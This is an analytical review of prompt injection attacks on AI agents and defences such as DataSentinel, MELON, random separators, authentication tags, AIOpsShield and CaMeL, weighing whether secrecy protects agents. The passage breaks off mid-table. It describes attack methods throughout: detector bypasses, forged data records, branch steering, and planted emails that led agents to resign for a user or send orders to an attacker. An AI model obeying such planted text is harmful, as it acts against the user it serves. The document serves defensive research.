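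The attacker never learned the secret word and did not need it, because the defence uses the word to test whether a text distracts the detector, and these texts distracted only the main model. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses (2023)* had already found the same weakness in an earlier version of the method, which missed planted texts that did not override the detector's instruction.

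Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) described a different attack in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, a few months before Nasr and colleagues. The word and the suspect text are part of the same input, so a planted text that doesn't contain the word can still get the detector to output it. This worked for about 94% of 500 random words. In full attacks, the detector caught between 1.3% and 53.5% of the planted texts, depending on what the attacker wanted the main model to do. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand and needed no access to the weights.

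Choudhary and colleagues argue that DataSentinel's training made the detector worse, because the trained detector missed far more of their attacks than the same model did before training. But the untrained model also flagged at least 79% of harmless texts, which weakens this comparison. They argue more convincingly that hiding the detector's instruction would not solve the problem. The detector and the main model receive different instructions, and an attacker can write a text that affects each differently without knowing exactly what either instruction says.

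### What a key for an agent would need

A usable key must be unpredictable, and the defender must be able to replace it after exposure. DataSentinel's word meets both conditions. For an agent, the model must also have no way to reveal the key, and the word fails here because the detector is meant to output it. The attack by Nasr and colleagues suggests one more condition, that an attack should be impossible without the key. A good cipher meets this condition, but DataSentinel does not, because an attacker can get planted text to the agent without knowing the word.

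The last two conditions are hard to meet together. A password that the mail software uses to log in can stay outside the model's input, so the model can't reveal it. But the password doesn't help the model distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's, and a misled agent can still send email through the software. A key meant to help the model distinguish the two has to be in its input, where planted text can refer to it.

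### Random separators and authentication tags

Many developers put markers around outside text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. If the markers are always the same, an attacker who knows them can write a false closing marker and continue as though the outside text had ended. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) therefore choose a random pair of separators for each request from a list of 84 selected for their resistance to attack. Their method can also vary the wording of the system prompt.

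They calculate the success rate of an attacker who knows the whole list of n separators and guesses one as

1/n + (n − 1)/n · p

where p is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. With 100 separators and p at 5%, the result is 5.95%. Only about one percentage point of this comes from guessing correctly, so even an endless list would leave the attacker with 5%. Most of the protection has to come from a low p, which depends on how well the model respects the separators and not on how well the defender hides them. In their tests with 1,200 attack texts, success ranged from 1.83% on GPT-3.5 to 8.17% on Llama 3. These were known kinds of attack, so p could be much higher for an attacker who adapts to the method.

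*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the list with a new separator for every request, which software computes from the time, a session number and a random value. A separator that leaks in one answer is therefore useless to an attacker in the next request. Separators can still leak, though, and the model repeated them every time a test text asked it to, with both the old method and the new one.

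The new separators cut the success rate of one attack on Llama 3.3 from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash the rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. The improvement on Llama probably didn't happen because the new separators are unpredictable. The attack was a fixed text, and no separator leaked in any of those runs, so the attacker was not exploiting knowledge of the old ones. The new separators also look different, with long codes and clear labels for beginning and end, which may have made the model more likely to follow them.

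A retest from November 2026 included all three kinds of secret. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) converted three existing agent benchmarks into prompt injection tests and used a language model to improve each attack over up to 12 rounds. The version of spotlighting they tested puts a new random marker around tool results in each run. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Defence | Personal assistant | Customer service | Command line |
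|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 45.9% | 44.4% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 43.5% | 28.9% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% |
| Random marker | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% |

The random marker did best on two of the three benchmarks, but attacks still succeeded at least a fifth of the time. Each figure comes from a single run with fewer than 90 attacks, so small differences mean little. A determined attacker might also do better than these attacks did, because Wang, Xiang and colleagues seem to have prepared one text for each case and used it unchanged against every defence.

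Many of these attacks changed a detail of something the user wanted. In one, a merchant's product listing included a false notice that the customer's delivery address had changed, and the agent sent the order to the attacker's address. An attack like this could succeed even if the secrets behind all three defences stayed hidden. A marker that identifies the listing as data doesn't show whether the merchant has the right to change the address. MELON's second run has no order to place, so it may not produce a matching call. DataSentinel's detector can still repeat its secret word after reading a text that looks like an ordinary record.

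Authentication tags come closer to a real key, because a program outside the model checks them. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generates five new tags for each query with a standard cryptographic function. Two of them mark the user's instruction and the outside text. The model may answer every instruction it finds, but it has to put its answer to the user inside one secret tag and any other answers inside another. An ordinary program then passes on only the text inside the tag for the user's answer.

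The method addresses a weakness of random markers, which is that the model still has to choose between the defender's instruction to ignore further instructions and the attacker's planted instruction to ignore earlier ones. With tags, the model can obey both, and the program discards the wrong answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, even for attackers who knew the method but not the tags. Those models are long obsolete, and the tests came a year before the long adaptive searches by Nasr and colleagues.

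The tags are unpredictable and change with every query, but the model has to read and write them. A model that mistakes a planted instruction for part of the user's request will put the result inside the correct tag, and the program will accept it. The check shows that the model attributed the answer to the user, which is the judgement an injection is designed to corrupt.

### The system prompt as a secret

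Some operators try to keep the system prompt secret, but it is a poor secret to depend on. People write it in ordinary language, so an attacker can guess much of it from what the product does. The operator can rewrite it after a leak, but the new version has to describe the same job, so it will probably resemble the old one. Attackers can also get the model to reveal it, as the extraction experiments showed.

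An operator should write the system prompt on the assumption that attackers will read it. Passwords and access codes belong in the software that carries out tool calls, where the model never sees them. That software should also enforce important rules. For example, a bank's assistant might not be allowed to transfer more than £500 without approval. If this rule is only in the system prompt, an attacker who reads the prompt learns the limit, and only the model enforces it. A check in the payment software still works when the attacker knows the limit and has fooled the model.

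## Does secrecy protect an agent? The argument and its objections

The case against relying on secrecy to defend an agent has four premises:

1. Hiding a fact protects an agent only if attackers who lack the fact do clearly worse than attackers who have it.
2. For many facts about agents, attackers who lack them do about as well.
3. Attackers can learn many of the other facts cheaply.
4. Hiding facts also keeps out independent testers, who would have found weaknesses for the operator to repair.

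Operators should therefore not depend on a design that is safe only while it stays hidden, though they can still keep its details secret.

The argument is not quite a proof. It covers only "many" facts, so there may be others that would help attackers a great deal and are hard to discover, such as an unannounced filter in an agent that only a company's own staff can use. An operator could rely on keeping such a fact secret, but would need good reason to think that it would help attackers a great deal and that it will stay hidden.

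### When hiding a fact helps

Secrecy can hurt attackers in ways that a success rate doesn't show. Suppose an attacker who knows some fact succeeds in 2% of attempts, and one who doesn't succeeds in 1%. If failures have no consequences, the uninformed attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of 50, but eventually succeeds. Now suppose the defender notices one failure in twenty on average, and shuts the attacker out the first time. The chance of succeeding before being shut out is 29% for the informed attacker and 17% for the other. Secrecy is therefore more useful to an operator who watches for failed attacks, which is close to the opposing view that Saltzer and Schroeder recorded in their footnote.

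Some facts help attackers much more than others. Knowing the right names for the user and the model added at most 4.1 percentage points to the attacker's success rate, but knowing about the MELON defence added 19. An operator therefore can't assume that one fact is useless to attackers because another was.

An attack that succeeds without a fact puts a ceiling on what hiding that fact can achieve. No success rate can exceed 100%, so

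gain(k) ≤ 100% − success rate of attackers who lack k

The attack on IT-operations agents succeeded 90% of the time without knowledge of the model, so knowing the model could have added at most 10 points in those trials. The search run without knowledge of MELON still succeeded in about three-quarters of the cases, 19 points below the search that used such knowledge, so secrecy gave some protection there but not enough.

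A failed black-box attack shows much less than a successful one. If attackers succeed 2% of the time, secrecy could be lowering their success rate by anything up to 98 percentage points. The agent may be robust, secrecy may be protecting it, or the attackers may be unskilled. One small attacker model never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra until it had practised on easier models. Its early failures reflected its lack of practice rather than the target's robustness or secrecy.

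### Two identical agents

Suppose two companies run the same agent, with the same model, system prompt, tools, filters and permissions, but one publishes the whole design and the other keeps it secret. Any given email has the same effect on both agents, because publication doesn't change how a model processes text. It only affects which emails attackers think of sending.

Suppose two companies run agents with the same weaknesses, but only the first publishes its agent's design. On the first day, the hidden agent is at least as safe as the published one. If attackers succeed in 30% of attempts on the published agent and 5% on the hidden one, the second company may conclude that its engineers have done well. But if an employee leaks the design, its rate could rise from 5% to 30% overnight. If the published agent's rate were only 6%, a leak would hardly matter.

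The second company can find out which situation it is in without publishing anything. It can give one group of testers the full design and an equally skilled group no information about it, then compare their results. Tests by outsiders who know nothing about the design can't answer the question alone, however many the company pays for.

An attack text developed against the published agent will also work on its hidden twin, even if the attacker doesn't know that the two are identical. Real agents are rarely exact copies, but companies build them from a fairly small number of models and from public software, so an agent with a secret design may still share weaknesses with one that anybody can study.

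### How long a secret lasts

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy and computer experts distrust it. He compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but anyone who sees this will walk around the pit next time. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they can tell others.

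Swire's example from computing is a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. An attacker with one copy has a one in twelve chance of success. An attacker who can get more copies tries the ways in one by one, needs 6.5 attempts on average to find the safe one, and then posts the answer online. On this account, a secret key is useful because it makes every attack a first attack. Learning one user's key doesn't help anyone read another user's messages.

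Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, thought the comparison misleading. On a mailing list where Swire was defending a later version of the model, Aitel (2004) pointed out that researchers mostly look for flaws in a program on their own machines, where they control it entirely, can restore it to an earlier state whenever they like, and attack nobody. He named web applications as one of the few exceptions, because they run on somebody else's computer.

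An agent on an open model is ordinary software in Aitel's sense if the rest of its design is available too. An agent on a closed model is more like a web application. The attacker can buy access, but every test runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can record it or close the account. An internal agent that reads a company's mail and never answers outsiders is closest to Swire's pit, since an attacker may get few attempts and learn little from them. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post that praises Swire's model, notes that how much an attacker learns from each attempt is hard to estimate. With agents, the attacker can get anything from a full transcript to nothing.

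So the premise that attackers can easily learn the remaining facts is strong for products on sale and weaker for private agents. It is also getting stronger, because AI agents can do the probing.

### Seven memory defences

Microsoft researchers tested this in hardware. A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as a small electrical charge in cells arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a malicious program reads the same rows very often, which can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip bits there. This lets the program corrupt data it has no permission to touch. Memory manufacturers build in defences but disclose little about them, as Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues complain in *Stop! Hammer Time*, and researchers have bypassed those defences anyway.

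Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, tested AI agents against seven defences with white-box, grey-box and black-box knowledge. The agents had to find sequences of memory accesses that would flip bits, trigger as many protective refreshes as possible, or stall the memory controller (the circuit that manages access to the memory) as much as possible. They achieved these goals however much information the researchers withheld. Saroiu and colleagues conclude that design secrecy "should not be counted as a defense layer".

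Few experiments deliberately vary how much the attacker knows about the design, and this one found what the argument against secrecy predicts. But all seven defences were "underprovisioned", meaning they had too few resources for full protection. Each had a way through, and the agents found it without knowing the design. The result doesn't show how much secrecy would add to a defence that was nearly strong enough, where an attacker might need the details to find the last gap. Even when agents reached a goal at all three levels, it may have taken more effort at some levels than at others.

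Attacks on memory and on an email assistant differ in what the attacker can observe. Someone who owns a similar memory chip can check whether a bit has flipped as often as they like. An attacker who has bought a copy of an agent can test it in much the same way, though a language model may react differently each time. An attacker who plants one email and never hears back gets no such feedback. The AI agents in this study were also the attackers, not the targets, so the study is mainly evidence about how easily attackers can get past a hidden design. It provides almost no evidence about what makes a language model obey planted text.

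People have also worked out hidden memory defences without relying on AI agents in this way. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) were the first to reverse engineer the undisclosed defences in DDR5, a recent type of memory. They found considerably fewer blind spots than in the previous generation, and an attack had to keep track of thousands of refresh operations to exploit them. Even after they had uncovered the design, DDR5 was harder to attack than the previous generation because its design was better.

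### Keeping out testers

Secrecy can also hinder defenders. Designers of memory controllers could add their own Rowhammer defences, but to protect the rows next to a busy one, they need to know how the rows are laid out, and DRAM manufacturers keep this secret. *The Price of Secrecy* (Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar, 2022) describes the vulnerabilities, inefficiencies and extra overhead that result.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, argue that relying on secrecy is risky and can create a false sense of security, and they apply this general argument to AI. They accept that hiding a system can help protect it. If a company builds in the best available security and then keeps quiet about it, attackers have more work to do. But they add that, in the experience of security engineers, closed designs tend to become weaker over time because fewer people examine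 them.

Hall and colleagues' main example is anonymised data. Companies once published customers' records with the names removed, believing this protected privacy. Around the 2000s, researchers identified people in records that AOL and Netflix had released. Organisations became more careful, and theorists developed differential privacy, which makes it possible to state precisely how much a published statistic can reveal about one person. Hall and colleagues think AI developers are at the stage that software companies have partly moved past. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings.

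This is an argument from history, and Hall and colleagues mostly discuss transparency in AI rather than security against attackers. Defences against prompt injection offer more direct support. The papers that introduced MELON and DataSentinel described their designs and reported test results that looked excellent, and other researchers then used the designs to show how the defences fail. If a company had developed MELON in private, it might still believe the first results.

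There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that openness always helps. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from a model of how software improves as testers find flaws and programmers fix them. After t hours of testing, the chance that the next hour exposes a flaw is about

K / t

where K depends on how good the program was to begin with. Now suppose that hiding the design makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers are slower, but testers have been slower too and have left more flaws behind. The two effects cancel, and the rate is still K/t.

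The cancellation fails if insiders can see the design and outsiders can't. Suppose that insiders test both of the identical agents for t₀ hours, and that outsiders then test each of them for x hours. Under Anderson's model, an attacker's chance of finding a flaw in the next hour is about

K / (t₀ + x) for the published agent

K / (λ · t₀ + x) for the hidden agent

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 4 and no outsider tests either agent, the hidden agent is four times as hard to break as the published one. If outsiders test each agent for 100 times as long as the insiders did, the hidden one is only 3% harder to break. Publishing can also attract extra testers. If they add more than 3t₀ hours of testing, three times what the insiders did, the published agent becomes the safer one.

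The model assumes that programmers fix each flaw as soon as somebody finds it, which is often untrue of agents. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but no single line makes a language model obey a forged notice. The developer has to retrain the language model or move the decision into ordinary software. If the operator can do neither, outsiders' reports won't make the agent safer, while attackers can still read the published design. Of the argument's premises, the claim that secrecy keeps out useful testers therefore depends most on the operator. For a small company that can't retrain its model, I would give it less weight than the others.

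### Attackers who don't try very hard

Secrecy might be worth having even if it fails against experts, because most attackers are not experts. Swire interviewed network security specialists and concluded that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who follow somebody else's instructions and get stuck if a step doesn't work. A hidden detail that an expert would get around in an hour may stop all the script kiddies, and other attackers may move on to an easier target.

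Evidence about real attackers partly supports this. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Software searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, Google's Gemini model judged whether each one was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. Many of the initial matches were teaching material about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, requests to add context to a summary, and attempts to promote one business over others. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

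A few injections aimed to steal data, and several told the reader's AI assistant to delete all the files on the computer. Google thought these deletion instructions were unlikely to work. It did not find significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, also found both harmless and malicious injections.

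But these people were not studying their targets. Hiding an assistant's system prompt, tools or filters would not stop someone who writes a web page telling any assistant that reads it to delete files. Secrecy stops only attackers who would use the hidden information and can't get it another way. Such attackers exist, but their number shrinks as automated attackers take over work that used to need skill. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because AI makes them cheaper.

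The survey probably also understates how skilled attackers are. A search for phrases such as "if you are an AI" will mostly find crude injections, and would have missed a false diagnosis that reads like an ordinary error report. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email and server logs. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If the number kept growing at that rate, it would triple in a year.

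### Hiding which model it is

Attacks transfer poorly between models, which gives an operator a better reason for secrecy. Strings prepared with GCG on a small open model worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5. An attacker that practised on the target model did up to 47 points better than one that hadn't. An operator who conceals the model's name could therefore force attackers to practise on the wrong one.

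Shannon's argument about codebreakers who don't know the type of cipher also applies to agents. If an agent could be running on any of ten models, an attacker has at most ten times as much preparation to do. A secret with ten equally likely values contains about 3.3 bits of information, while DataSentinel's seven random letters contain about 33. The attacker can also narrow the choice by asking the agent questions or watching how it browses, and can start with the most popular model. Some attacks written in ordinary language work on many models without adjustment.

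Concealing the model's name still takes very little effort, and it may delay an attacker who gets only one or two attempts. But it would be a mistake to choose a weaker model, or to give the agent more permissions, because the name is hidden.

### The defender's head start

A developer can see things that outsiders can't, and may be able to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Before finalizing an injection, this attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker model then revises the draft and tries again.

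OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker gets better feedback than outside attackers do. Some of the strategies its attacker found had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one attack, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users.

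Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes similar automated testing. One method adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that raise the probability of success, which requires the model's own scores. Another, adapted from TAP, uses only the model's text output, which is all an outsider would see.

This is the best argument for keeping something secret, and it matches the case in Anderson's model where only insiders have full access. But OpenAI's advantage comes from private access to the model's weights and reasoning. It doesn't need to hide the list of tools or how the safeguards work, and it publicly described its testing method. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model doesn't have that access, so hiding its own system prompt gives it no comparable head start.

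A defender's head start is also temporary. Anderson gives the extreme example of a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and can find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, so the chance that these include the attacker's is only one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the flaws are unrelated. Weaknesses in language models are often related, and training against one attack may stop many similar ones, which would improve the defender's odds.

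OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so the size of its advantage is unknown. It says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise describes it as a problem that can't be solved once and then set aside. Both companies are in effect planning for attackers to find some attacks before they do.

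### Publishing a defence

Some attackers who would never have worked out how a defence operates can learn it from a paper. The 19 points that attackers gained from MELON's paper and code directly measure this effect. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of attacks on known software flaws, compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed to a limited audience. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more targets.

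That study concerns flaws, though, which are different from an agent's design. Publishing a flaw before it is repaired shows attackers exactly what to do. Hall and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. An operator can follow this practice for flaws and still be open about how the agent works.

Swire's later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, offers a way to decide case by case whether disclosure helps security. It classifies each case by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, and names the four combinations. The examples in the table apply these categories to agents.

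| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source: the code of a permission check in a widely used agent | Information sharing: a new injection that works on many agents |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain: the fact that an email assistant can read email | Military: the log entries that make one company's security team investigate |

Publishing MELON helped attackers, but it also led to a warning for anyone considering relying on it. For an operator with a better defence to switch to, that warning is more useful than MELON's secrecy would have been.

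Hall and colleagues suggest that AI developers may have more reason to withhold the numerical measures that many AI systems optimise, because people who know a measure can game it. An injection detector gives each text a score and blocks those above a threshold. An attacker with a copy of the detector can rewrite a text on their own computer until the score is low enough, without sending anything that the operator might notice. Keeping the detector private forces the attacker to experiment on the real agent, where the operator might notice the attempts.

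Swire makes a similar exception for surveillance. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing, so the camera works just as well the next time. Similarly, monitoring that only records what an agent does can stay secret through many attacks. Once it starts to block actions, attackers can learn its rules by seeing which attempts fail. An operator who wants to keep those rules secret could send suspicious actions to a person for review and give the same reply, after the same delay, whether or not the reviewer allows them.

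## Defences designed for an attacker who knows the system

Some researchers design defences assuming that attackers can read the whole design. They usually accept that planted text may mislead the model, so they surround it with ordinary software that limits what the model reads or can do. Knowing how that software works helps attackers only if it has a gap, so the value of each defence depends on where gaps can occur and who is likely to find them first.

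### Taking outsiders' text out of the logs

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield against their own attack on IT-operations agents. An agent that repairs faults needs to know that a login failed, but it usually does not need the name the visitor typed. AIOpsShield removes such text before the agent reads it. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini compare this to the standard advice that web developers clean all untrusted input.

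The company prepares the defence before it puts the agent into service:

1. The crawler from the attack program lists the site's pages and forms. Engineers can add any that it missed.
2. The attack program's request generator fills in every input it can, using a unique marker string in place of a false diagnosis.
3. The software searches all logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including altered or encoded copies. Wherever the marker appears, an outsider could have written that field.
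4. A language model writes a template for each kind of entry that contained the marker. The template separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, names those parts, and records which ones are untrusted. For strictly formatted entries, an ordinary program works out the structure.

Attackers can't influence the templates, because the telemetry at this stage contains no text from outside visitors. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces the untrusted parts with neutral labels. If an attacker tries to log in with a false diagnosis as the username, the agent reads that "User#12" failed to log in. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one username caused forty errors. Human engineers can read the original entry.

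The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues reran their attacks, none succeeded. However, this was an easy test, because the setup had used the same crawler and request generator as the attack, so it had probably already found any field that the attack could fill. Nobody in the rerun studied the templates to look for something they missed.

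The defence seemed to do little harm to the agent's ordinary work. On the 12 benchmark tasks that had shown how poorly the agent diagnosed faults, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without it. It failed every diagnosis task either way, so the test couldn't have detected any harm to diagnosis. The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and an unregistered database user, and neither involved what visitors typed. If an unusual surname crashed a booking form, AIOpsShield would hide the surname from the agent trying to find the cause.

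### Who can list the entry points better

AIOpsShield depends on its templates covering every field that an outsider can fill. If they do, the company could publish them all without helping an attacker, but if they miss a field, publishing them would help attackers find it.

Pasquini and colleagues think the defender is better placed to make the list, because the defender has the application's source code and the attacker has at most the same code. For a company's own private application, this is a good argument. Engineers can search the code for every statement that writes to a log, including those for errors that no visitor has yet caused, while an outsider has to discover them by trial and error.

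But an attacker needs only one field that the defender missed. Suppose each template covers one field, and the setup has an independent 99% chance of finding each one. It would find all 12 fields on the hotel site 89% of the time, but all 132 on the shop only 27% of the time. Real omissions are more likely to come in groups. For example, a request generator that never completes a purchase may miss every error that occurs after payment.

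The advantage also shrinks when a company uses software it didn't write. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud providers record some text exactly as outsiders supply it, including the names of stored objects, request parameters and the string a browser sends to identify itself. The company may not have the provider's source code. If a component is open source, the attacker can read its code too. Any new release may add a log message, so the company has to repeat the setup whenever the software changes.

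Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some telemetry may have no structure for a template to capture. They also recommend checking the templates by hand, because a language model wrote the patterns and they may fail on unexpected input. AIOpsShield cleans only the entries that match a template, so a stricter version could withhold the rest from the agent. Gaps in the templates would then keep some information from the agent instead of letting an attack through.

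### Planning before reading

An email assistant can't do its job without reading text from strangers. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent use such text without letting the text choose the agent's actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps:

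1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the agent reads any outside data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results as variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs information from a text, it calls a second, quarantined model. This model reads the text but has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer as another variable.
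4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter applies the operator's policies, which are short programs that check the tool, its inputs and their tags. It then allows or refuses the call.

In one example from the CaMeL paper, the agent's plan is to read a chat channel, extract Bob's email address and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". Suppose a stranger posts an instruction there to remove everyone from the channel. The planning model never reads it, the quarantined model can't call any tools, and the plan has no step for removing anyone. The instruction therefore has no effect, even if the stranger knows exactly how CaMeL works.

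Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity. It means that trusted information, such as the user's instruction, determines a plan, and the agent's tool calls stay within it. Outside data can affect which branch the agent takes, but can't add a new one. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter works correctly and that the user's request is trustworthy. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planning model will read it.

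The stranger in the chat channel can still post a false address for Bob, which would leave the plan unchanged but send the message to the wrong person. The tags and policies are meant to prevent this. For example, a policy can forbid sending messages to an address from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address comes from the same channel, so this policy would block the legitimate task too. The operator has to give up the task, ask the user to confirm the address, or accept the risk.

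### What the guarantee costs

Even without policies, CaMeL makes tasks harder, because the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to make CaMeL work reasonably well. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve at planning.

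Strict policies reduce task completion much more. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, the agent completed 86.5% of its tasks without CaMeL and 36.5% with CaMeL's strictest setting. In that setting, if an untrusted value decides which branch the program takes, the interpreter also treats what happens in that branch as affected by the value. In the tests in *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With SecureClaw's own defence, which lets the agent plan step by step, it completed 59.

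Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planning model can't write the steps in advance because they are in the email.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible because its planner chooses one action at a time. It gives data two labels, which *SPA* (2026) explains with rules from older computer security. The confidentiality label limits where sensitive data may go, and the integrity label stops untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs. Once the planner reads an untrusted email, all its later actions carry the email's label, and the software may have to refuse most of the useful ones. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that keeping the email in a variable the planner can't read avoids this.

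### Later versions of CaMeL

CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, as the plan runs. Suppose a company requires its incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks an approval step, CaMeL might detect this only after the agent has carried out a long investigation. CaMeLoT, a version by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and uses an established verification tool to look for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it allows for more repetitions of a loop than could occur.

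Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator puts the summary into its request to a messaging agent. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its plan.

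They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool has some user request that breaks the guarantee. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the messaging agent's planner reads only "send the provided content to the recipient". Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance benchmark, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points.

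An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to protect in this way, because its planner can't predict what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possibilities in advance. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Agents with this protection achieved at most 57% of the performance of leading models without it.

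Knowing the design can help an attacker here. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the model reading the screen clicked on it, which opened the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the agent follows its plan but false information makes it take the branch the attacker wants. They assume an attacker who knows the task and the tools and can roughly predict the plan. This attacker can't add a step, but can guess which existing steps are worth exploiting.

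### False data without instructions

Choi and colleagues studied attacks that contain no instruction for the agent to obey. Tool results usually arrive as structured records, in which punctuation separates trusted fields, such as an email's sender, from untrusted ones, such as its body. The attacker writes an email whose body looks like the end of one record and the start of another that names a colleague as the sender. The mail software treats all of this text as the body of one email, but the model may read it as two emails.

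Escaping, the usual way of marking punctuation in outside text as harmless, does not reliably prevent this. A conventional program recognises a separator only if it matches exactly, but a language model may accept text that resembles one. In tests of six models from late 2025, the false records fooled them 31–43% of the time in JSON, a common data format, and 33–100% of the time in summaries of web pages.

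Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on real products. On a shopping site, a false product review described a "Read More" button and gave it the reference number of the real "Buy Now" button. This could trick Claude in Chrome and two other browser agents into buying a product while summarising its reviews. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI treated a stranger's comment on a programming site as if the project maintainer had written it. These programming agents ask the user before running a command, but their explanations repeated the false information, so a user would probably have approved the command.

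The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. For open-source tools, the format is in the code. If a closed product formats the data on the user's machine, an attacker can run a copy and inspect it. If a remote server formats the data, the attacker may have to get the model to output the format, which is less reliable.

For a comparison of defences, the team added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran the agent on GPT-5.2. Its 935 ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with any of the defences, and 0.2% with none. The false data did much better:

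| Defence | Success of false-data attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
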